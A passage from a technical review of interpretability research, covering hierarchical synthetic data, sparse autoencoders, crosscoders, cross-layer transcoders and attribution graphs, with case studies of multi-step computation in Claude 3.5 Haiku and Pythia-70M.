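The untrained network already allows 68.6% accuracy at the highest level in the table. DeBERTa improves on that by only 9 points, though it does very well at the lower levels. Allen-Zhu and Li think the gain is small because a model can usually predict a masked token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so training puts little pressure on it to work out the rest of the tree. If so, a network learns only the levels that help it perform its training task.

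When Allen-Zhu and Li probed the other layers, they could read symbols near the root only in the deeper ones. These symbols also took longer to appear during training. For one grammar, after 5 epochs the original GPT-2 design gave 99.5% accuracy just above the tokens but 68.7% four levels higher, about what an untrained network gives. After 100 epochs, accuracy at the higher level had risen to 80.5%. Cagnetta and colleagues found that all levels emerge together, but the two results are compatible because they varied the amount of data, not the length of training.

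### Do the transformers parse?

The standard way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which solves small pieces and reuses the answers. If one stretch of tokens forms a B, the next stretch forms a C, and a rule expands A into B and C, then the two stretches together form an A. A transformer that parses this way would have to store its result for the first stretch and fetch it when it reaches the end of the second.

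Allen-Zhu and Li found two signs of this. First, a probe can read a phrase's symbol from the position of the phrase's last token or its immediate neighbours. Second, after they subtracted the average effect of distance, attention from the end of one phrase went mainly to the ends of the nearest preceding phrases, where the stored results would be.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from probes and attention patterns rather than from changing the stored symbols and checking whether the predictions change to match. The fixed-attention model is also a problem for this account, because it can't direct its attention to the ends of phrases, yet its symbols are as easy to read as those of the model with relative positions. Its predictions diverged more from the correct next-token probabilities (0.00112) than that model's did (0.00043), but less than those of the original GPT-2 design (0.00455).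 Attention to the ends of phrases may improve the predictions, but a network can evidently represent the tree without it.

### Images that change class but keep their parts

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) used one to look for levels in photographs. They added noise to ImageNet images for part of the full 1,000 steps, then let the model remove it.

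With little noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. At around half the full number of steps, the images suddenly changed class, but some parts survived. One dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and the shape of a car's headlights reappeared in the armrests of a sofa.

Sclocchi and colleagues measured this by passing 10,000 original images and their altered versions through ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier. The similarity between originals and altered versions fell gradually in the early layers but dropped sharply in the final outputs near the halfway point. After that point, similarity was highest in the early layers.

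This is the opposite of what one might expect, because noise normally destroys fine detail first. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the low spatial frequencies of an image, which carry its broad patterns, outlast the high ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes noise as removing fine details and leaving coarse patterns, by analogy with renormalisation, a physics framework for describing systems at different scales.

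In the random hierarchy model, noise can make the class unrecoverable before the parts become so. Sclocchi and colleagues calculated the best possible guess for every symbol in the tree, given noisy tokens and full knowledge of the rules. Let $f = m/v^{s-1}$ be the fraction of all strings of $s$ symbols that the rules allow. If a guess at one level is wrong with a small probability $\delta$, the guess one level up is wrong with a probability of about $sf\delta$. The factor $s$ appears because any of the $s$ symbols could be wrong, and the factor $f$ appears because many errors produce a string that the rules forbid and so can be corrected.

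With the values in the main calculation ($s=2$, $m=8$, $v=32$), $sf$ is 0.5, so small errors halve at each level and the class can still be recovered. If the noise is too strong, errors grow until recovering the class is no better than guessing. Adding levels sharpens the boundary between these two outcomes. A token or low-level symbol depends less on this chain of levels, so its chance of surviving changes smoothly with the noise. If $sf$ is greater than 1, even small errors grow, and in a very deep tree any noise makes the class unrecoverable.

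The researchers also trained a seven-layer convolutional network on a hierarchy with seven known levels. As with ConvNeXt on photographs, similarity dropped most sharply in the top layers and was greatest in the bottom layers after the class had changed. This supports using ConvNeXt's layers as a stand-in for the unknown levels of a photograph, but it doesn't prove that photographs have a similar hierarchy. Early layers may also respond to large patches of colour, which survive noise well, so some of the similarity could come from these rather than from paws and ears. However, Sclocchi and colleagues report that simpler models of data, such as Gaussian mixtures, fail to reproduce their main observations.

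### How much of this applies to natural data?

These experiments make it plausible that networks learn levels because the data have levels and the lower ones provide some information about the task. But the trees in these experiments are much more regular than natural data. In a context-free grammar, once a symbol is fixed, its expansion is independent of the rest of the tree, whereas the two headlights of a car usually match. The grammars also have the same number of levels everywhere, while a sentence can contain a clause within a clause next to a single word. Parley and colleagues name this uniform depth as a limitation of their theory.

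The trees also model only parts and wholes, not the relation between general and specific concepts that matters for feature splitting. Testing sparse autoencoders on that relation requires a different kind of synthetic tree.

A harder synthetic grammar is not necessarily closer to real language. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from annotated English sentences. That grammar produces sentences averaging 28 tokens and has little local ambiguity, so a model may not need anything like dynamic programming to handle it. The synthetic strings also lacked the mistakes found in real text. When the researchers randomly replaced tokens at the start of a string at a rate of 15%, models trained on clean strings completed it correctly only about 30% of the time. Training on strings with errors raised this to 60–82%, depending on the type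 of error.

Cagnetta and colleagues made one numerical comparison with natural images, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. If images have three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol, as they assumed, the formula predicts that networks need roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which they find comparable to what modern networks require. But nobody has counted the levels or rules in a photograph, and the predicted range is wide enough to fit many results. With four levels instead of three, the range would be about 6,000 to 500,000.

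A better test would measure the invariance directly. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest swapping synonyms in text and checking whether a language model's representations stay the same. This requires only pairs of expressions that mean the same in context, not the complete tree. If the theory carries over to language models, short synonymous phrases should become indistinguishable at earlier layers than longer ones.

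## How can a feature be followed from one layer to the next?

Unlike the artificial grammars, a trained language model comes with no list of its features, so researchers have to find the features at each layer and then work out how they connect. Sparse autoencoders help only with finding them. Each one learns its dictionary separately, so latent 500 at layer 4 has no particular relation to latent 500 at layer 5. Reading the weights between layers, as Olah and colleagues did for curves, doesn't work either, because the path from one dictionary to the next runs through attention and thousands of MLP neurons, many of which have several meanings.

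### Matching latents after training

The approach that takes the least compute is to look for similar latents in neighbouring layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), using existing SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer. They recorded the latents' activations on 10 million tokens and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer, over 6 billion pairs in total. For each pair, they measured correlation, necessity (how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is) and sufficiency (how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is).

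Some latents continue almost unchanged from layer to layer. Latents for panic form a chain from layer 0 to layer 5, in which each layer's latent closely matches the next, with a correlation of 0.96 or more. GPT-3.5's labels for these latents range from "the word 'panic'" to "a sense of urgency or crisis", so comparing labels would have been a poor way to find the chain.

With a correlation of 0.95 as the cutoff, more than half of the latents at each layer have no match in the neighbouring layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. To check whether the next SAE had failed to learn the missing features, Balcells and colleagues looked for them in the part of the activation that it did not reconstruct, and found no sign of them there. They suggest that these features may have split or merged with others.

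They also looked for new latents that combine earlier ones. For example, a layer-2 latent for Estonia is practically never active unless two layer-1 latents are active too, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The paper likens this to an AND gate, but an AND gate would also be active whenever both inputs are, which high necessity does not establish. In the paper's OR gates, either of two earlier latents guarantees that the later one is active, but the later one may also have other causes.

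A bigger problem is that similarity between latents does not show that one causes the other. All three latents in the Estonia example could be responding independently to the word "Estonia", which the residual stream carries from the embedding onwards. When Balcells and colleagues set earlier latents to zero and measured the change in later ones, the size of the change was only weakly related to the correlation between the latents. They still think it more plausible than not that the earlier latent in a closely correlated pair affects the later one, but they describe their graph as primarily correlational.

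Matching can also work without any text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compared the decoder vectors of SAEs for Gemma 2, a Google language model. If $d_i^A$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $A$, they search for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimizes the total squared distance:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \|d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\|^2.$$

Activations get larger with depth, but decoder vectors have similar lengths at every layer. The growth appears instead in the latents' thresholds, the values they must exceed to become active. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiplied each decoder vector by its latent's threshold before comparing vectors across layers, which improved the matches.

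A language model then judged whether the labels of matched latents meant the same thing. It judged that almost none did in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAEs trained on those layers, which differ greatly in how many latents are active at once. The matching is also too rigid to show how features combine, because it gives every latent exactly one partner, even if the latent has no counterpart or two later latents have replaced it. The only sign of a bad match is then a large distance between the paired latents.

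### One dictionary for several layers

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. If $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, its usual form is

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_\ell,$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. There is a single code $z$, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes along the way. Six separate SAEs need six latents for the panic feature. A crosscoder may need only one.

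A stricter design uses the same encoder at every layer. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, included both designs in a comparison on eight language models. They measured the strength of each latent's links to the latents in the next layer by multiplying its decoder vector by their encoder vectors, then calculated the five strongest links' share of the total. In GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 37% for crosscoders, 23% for separate SAEs and 21% for the shared encoder. Giving latents the same index at every layer is evidently not enough to keep track of a feature, perhaps because its direction changes too much for one encoder.

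A crosscoder can show that a feature is present from layer 3 to layer 10, but not how the network computed it. The crosscoder computes each latent from all these layers together, so the activation at layer 10 helps determine whether the latent is active. But when the network computes layer 3, layer 10 hasn't been computed yet. A crosscoder latent therefore summarizes the network's state at several layers and can't represent a step in the computation from one layer to another.

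### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

To represent the steps, a transcoder imitates the MLP layer. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream from which the MLP at layer $\ell$ takes its input, and $y^\ell$ the MLP's output. Leaving out constant offsets, a transcoder computes

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^\ell a^\ell.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training is the same as for an SAE, except that the target is $y^\ell$. The latents replace the neurons as the source of nonlinearity, so we no longer have to trace a feature through neurons with several meanings.

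Ordinary transcoders still need a new latent at each layer for a feature that persists. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this with the cross-layer design familiar from the CLIP experiments, in which latents also contribute to later layers:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Chatzoudis and colleagues describe this as a special kind of crosscoder. The encoder of each latent takes its input from one layer only, so no latent depends on later layers. Training fits all layers together with the loss

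$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins all the decoder vectors of latent $i$ into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings chosen by the researcher. Since tanh never exceeds 1, an active latent adds at most $\lambda$ to the loss, no matter how many layers it contributes to.

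Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained such transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other groups can train smaller versions. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 latents per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

Circuits are harder to read from the weights between latents than from the weights of InceptionV1, because millions of latents share one residual stream and their vectors overlap. The direct weight from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is the inner product of $t$'s encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors through which $s$ contributes to the layers before $t$. Even among the largest positive weights, Ameisen and colleagues found many between latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They tried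 weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together, which made the strongest connections easier to interpret. However, this can make a tiny weight look important, and it misses cases in which one latent keeps another inactive. They therefore work mostly with one prompt at a time.

### How to compute an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which latents contributed to which others on a single prompt, such as "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

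The researchers run the model on a prompt and record its activations, then replace every MLP output with its reconstruction. The reconstruction is never exact, so they add back the difference at each layer and token as a constant, called an error node. This restores the original activations on that prompt.

Next, the researchers freeze the network's two remaining nonlinear parts, attention patterns and normalization. Attention patterns determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and normalization divides an activation by a measure of its size. Both depend on the activations. Fixing them at their values for this prompt turns attention into a weighted sum and normalization into division by a constant, so the only nonlinearity left is each latent's threshold.

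The contribution of latent $s$ to latent $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt. The effective weight $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of $s$ adds to the input of $t$ through all the residual and attention paths between them that don't pass through another latent. Token embeddings and error nodes also have edges to $t$. Apart from constant offsets, all these contributions add up exactly to $t$'s pre-activation, the value before JumpReLU applies the threshold. A single backward pass from $t$ gives all the contributions.

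Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of scaled edges, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is given by

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

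By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500.

The last step is to group similar latents by hand. In the example, three latents are active on "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, so the researchers merge the three into one "supernode". They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Some grouping is necessary because the latents are often too specific. For instance, no single latent was active in all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during".

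The procedure also works beyond language. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied it to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer that generates images from text. A graph for one image latent took about 40 minutes on one H100 and typically had about 10,000 nodes, because each latent counts separately at every position in the image. The researchers summed over positions to make the graph readable, which can hide contributions that cancel each other out.

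### How additive credit hides an "and"

The contributions to a latent's input in an attribution graph add up, but a threshold can make their effect on its activation nonadditive. Suppose a latent becomes active when its input exceeds 1.0. Two earlier latents contribute 0.6 each and an error node contributes 0.2, for a total of 1.4. Each earlier latent accounts for 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of the input, but removing either one would lower the total to 0.8 and make the latent inactive.

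If one of them is removed, the total falls to 0.8 and the target goes silent. The target therefore needs both latents, which is what one would call an "and", although 43% makes each look like a partial contributor. Removing the error node leaves 1.2, so the target doesn't need it. If all three contributions are twice as large, the percentages stay the same but either latent is enough:

| | First latent | Second latent | Error | Total | Credit to first latent | Total without first latent | Target still active? |
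|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 43% | 0.8 | No |
| "Or" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 | Yes |

The unscaled contributions and the threshold are enough to tell the two cases apart, but pruning uses the scaled edges, which are identical in both. Larger circuits make the problem worse, because the target may need some combinations of inputs but not others. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations to check.

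A latent that combines features, such as one that detects a wheel below a window, should need both parts, while one that detects any part of a car should need only one. The two could have attribution graphs with the same percentages, so the researcher has to remove inputs, separately and together, to find out which kind of latent it is.

### How closely do the graphs match the model?

The replacement model gives the same output as the original model on the prompt it was computed for because the error nodes make up every difference, so matching outputs on that prompt are not evidence that the graph is right.

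A harder test leaves out the error nodes and replaces all MLPs with the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues did this on tokens that the 18-layer model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. Their largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely token as the model in 50% of cases. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active latents per token. The largest one trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% and averaged 235 active latents. Reconstruction quality also varies with depth. For one version of CLIP, Chatzoudis and colleagues explained at least 96% of the variance in MLP outputs at the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

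Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from something other than errors, so it gives partial credit to nodes whose input comes partly from errors. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but these are different models, so the higher scores don't show that their transcoders are better.

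An error node also has no inputs, so every trace that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

None of these scores shows that the model uses the connections in the graph, so researchers test this by changing latents in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues removed latents on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another according to the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is much stronger support than Balcells and colleagues found for co-activation, but the agreement partly follows from the method. With attention frozen, an intervention will almost always confirm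 a direct edge, because both measure the same linear effect. Indirect effects, where changing one latent should change a second and thereby a third, are the informative cases.

The graphs do worse over longer distances. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original respond in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grow considerably over later layers. In their case studies, the researchers change whole supernodes, choose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often have to push latents to negative values instead of zero. Such tests can confirm that a group of latents matters in roughly the expected way, but they can't confirm every edge in the graph.

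Some evidence suggests that graphs are more useful than co-activation for choosing where to intervene. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct colour priors, the image model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Intervening on latents chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target latent alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on the same number of latents chosen by co-activation. Annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The graphs came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 latents, so the results don't show how often a randomly chosen graph would be useful.

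### When two steps look like one

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter, but may do so by leaving out real steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The graph from ordinary transcoders had a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The graph from cross-layer transcoders replaced them with latents at layer 1.

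Much of this shortening is probably harmless. The residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a feature for later layers to detect it. Seven Copenhagen latents in a row may just be the same feature being amplified. Merging them also prevents a single missing latent from breaking the trace.

But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which latents for the city and the country reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

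The loss function encourages shortcuts of this kind. Suppose the model computes one feature at layer 1 and uses it to compute another at layer 2. A cross-layer transcoder that represents both steps needs two active latents, which add at most $2\lambda$ to the loss. If the layer-1 latent supplies the layer-2 output directly, one latent is enough and the penalty is at most $\lambda$. Both versions can reconstruct the MLP outputs equally well, so training favours the version that skips a step. An ordinary transcoder can't take this shortcut because its latents contribute only to their own layer.

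There are limits to what one step can do. The input to a latent is a weighted sum, so a latent that adds up evidence from two numbers and is active for 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. The four inputs satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4),$$

and if both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must as well. A single latent for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step. A transcoder could still avoid that step by using a separate latent for each pair of numbers.

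It isn't clear that ordinary transcoders are more faithful overall. In tests that changed activations, both types responded in broadly similar directions. The ordinary ones had smaller errors one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their errors then accumulated slightly faster. Comparing the two graphs for the same prompt is a sensible check, since a step that appears in only one needs a separate test.

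### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns also removes much of the computation from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The graph therefore leaves out how the model finds the right earlier word, which is the whole task here.

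The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the correct option, but not to whatever made the model pick out 1945. The researchers had to search by hand to find three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these latents matter.

An attention pattern is harder to explain than a latent because the pattern depends on a match between two tokens. Each part of the explanation is therefore a pair of latents, one at each token, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. Draye and colleagues also freeze attention, and they call attention attribution an important next step.

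By default, the graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, a model may answer a question only because something has suppressed its latents for "can't answer". Mazur and colleagues partly address this by explaining the pre-activation of a chosen latent, which has a value even when the latent is inactive. The researcher still has to know which inactive latent to examine.

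Other groups can now test these limits on their own models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for computing attribution graphs on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts an interface for it. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

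### Training latents to predict the next layer's latents

All the methods so far train latents to reproduce activations or MLP outputs, and the connections between latents are a by-product. Kaneko and colleagues instead make the connection part of the training goal. In their sparse-to-sparse method, the encoder at layer $t$ keeps the $K$ largest latents, and the decoder predicts the residual stream one layer later:

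$$z^{(t)} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} h^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t)},\, K\big), \qquad \hat{h}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} z^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

Training has two phases. In the first, with 64 active latents, each layer learns to predict the next layer's activation. The second allows only 32 active latents and proceeds backwards from the last layer, which learns to preserve the model's output probabilities. Each earlier layer then passes its prediction $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$ through the next layer's encoder, which is already trained and stays fixed. This gives a predicted code $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$, and training minimizes its distance from the code of the real activation:

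$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \|\hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)}\|_2^2.$$

In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links of each latent made up 55% of its total link strength, compared with 37% for crosscoders and 34% for cross-layer transcoders. A control with the same training schedule but the original target did far worse, so the longer training doesn't explain the difference. But the result mainly confirms that the training worked, since the loss rewards almost the same property measured here.

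Kaneko and colleagues therefore put more weight on interventions. They used the latents to change the sentiment or truthfulness of the output, while keeping the overall change in the output probabilities equal across methods. Sparse-to-sparse latents had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and in 12 they were significantly better than every alternative. This is good evidence that the latents are useful for steering, but weaker evidence about the links between them, because the intervention adds to the latents at every layer at once and doesn't test whether changing one latent changes its supposed successor.

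The researchers followed the strongest links through GPT-2 Large and found a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", that kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. In other chains, a latent for speech split into one for what was said and one for who said it, and several latents for attribution merged. They say they don't yet have complete causal traces of how a feature changes across all layers.

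The measure of link strength also can't distinguish a latent that continues unchanged from one that combines with another to produce something new, because it depends on how few successors a latent has.

Another limitation is that the method's encoder receives the activation at only one token, although the method predicts the residual stream after a whole layer, including attention. In the sentence about Mozart's quartet, the method therefore could not predict a latent for the referent of "it", because the latent would have no predecessor at that token.

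## What has been found about composition across depth in language models?

Despite these gaps, researchers have traced several computations in which a language model combines features over more than one step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that these gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases can therefore show that the model sometimes works in a certain way, but not how often.

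### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a route that first identifies the state as Texas and then finds the capital of Texas, so the model isn't just recalling a similar sentence it memorised. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas latents and this group together activate latents that promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut alongside these two steps.

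Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly changed the "some capital" group, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the "some capital" group, the model no longer completed the prompt with a capital.

They then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They found the latents for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so a later part of the model must use the state to find the capital. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

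Lindsey and colleagues consider such changes in the output their most important validation, because some of the changes in other latents agree with the graph by construction.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two parallel paths, one that finds the approximate size of the sum and another that finds its last digit.

| | Coarse path | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
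| Both numbers together | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| The sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The answer is 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The latents in the middle row work like entries in an addition table, supplying the intermediate step that a latent for a sum depends on.

Anthropic researchers inhibited the latents for a number ending in 6. This weakened the exact path but left the coarse one mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the separation into two paths more strongly than any exact account of how the model produces the digits.

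The "6 plus 9" latent was also active on text without a written sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. The model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model can evidently use the same addition step in a different computation.

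A model can also use the result of one calculation in another. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the latents for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also activate later latents that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other latents, which respond to the type of expression, favour this intermediate use. This example goes further than the sum of 36 and 59 because the model builds on a result that it could also have given as its answer. However, this is only one graph, and Lindsey and colleagues say only that it suggests a general strategy.

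### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token, before the second line begins. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Latents for the sound of "it" activate latents for rhymes, which activate the latents for the candidate words.

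The candidates also affect the words in between. At the word "like", the "rabbit" latents activate latents that respond before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model's wording led towards "habit" instead.

To test this on other poems, the researchers activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems chosen at random. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of them. In the "rabbit" poem, such changes worked only at the newline token, which is good evidence that the choice happens there. But they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not plan in the rest, or the transcoder may lack the right latents.

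In this case, only the first part of the chain runs through successive layers at one token. Attention then makes the result available at later tokens, so analyzing only the last word would miss how the model chose it.

### Shared concepts in the middle layers

The clearest evidence about depth comes from prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the first few layers, latents at the final token identify the language. In the middle layers, latents at the same token represent the request for an opposite and combine with latents for smallness to activate the idea "large". The model then expresses this idea as a word in the language of the prompt.

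Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "opposite" latents with "synonym" latents taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages, although the latents had to be set to six times their normal activation. Of the 27 latents in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a broader measurement, which compared the latents active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. The "opposite" latents appear to work partly by changing where attention goes, which the graph can't show.

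### Subject-verb agreement in a six-layer model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers, numbered 0 to 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. To find the latents that matter for a task, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". If $m$ is the model's preference for "are" over "is", the effect of a latent $a$ is

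$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = a') - m(x),$$

where $x$ is the first prompt and $a'$ is the latent's value on the second. This measures how far the preference would move if only that latent changed from singular to plural. Computing it separately for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients and checked a sample against the exact values.

One task was to continue "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". The circuit has several steps:

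- At "athlete", latents detect that the subject is singular.
- At "that", other latents detect the start of a relative clause.
- At "like", attention brings in the number of the subject.
- Later latents promote singular verb forms.

The circuit for a different construction, with subjects such as "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its latents with the circuit described above. In simple sentences, early-layer detectors for singular and plural nouns feed later-layer latents that respond to anything predicting a singular or plural verb.

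To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, the researchers set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full preference for the correct verb. The relative-clause circuit has 86 nodes and scores 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Marks and colleagues chose a high cutoff to keep the nodes few enough to label by hand.

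Across the agreement tasks, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This comparison makes the latents look more efficient than they are, because some of the nodes are error terms that can each hold a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. However, ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task even with all the error terms left in place, which is fairer evidence that the latents matter.

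Composition can also continue into the last layer of this model. For lists such as "Chapter 1... Chapter 2... Chapter 3... Chapter", some attention latents in layer 3 respond to succession in general, for letters as well as numbers. Others respond to the repetition of a particular number. The two kinds combine in layer 5 into a latent that promotes "4" after "3" only in lists of this kind. Several steps in a graph don't always form a single chain, though. In another circuit, which predicts "to" after phrases such as "They were excited" and "They asked us", two mechanisms both affect the output without fully combining.

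### What happens when a layer is skipped

These circuits show that composition occurs, but a few traced examples can't show whether models use most of their layers for it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated this by removing layers. They mainly used Llama 3.1 70B and ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream before layer $\ell$, and let $c_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ be what the layer adds. The researchers ran the model once normally and once without layer $s$, then measured the relative change in what each later layer adds:

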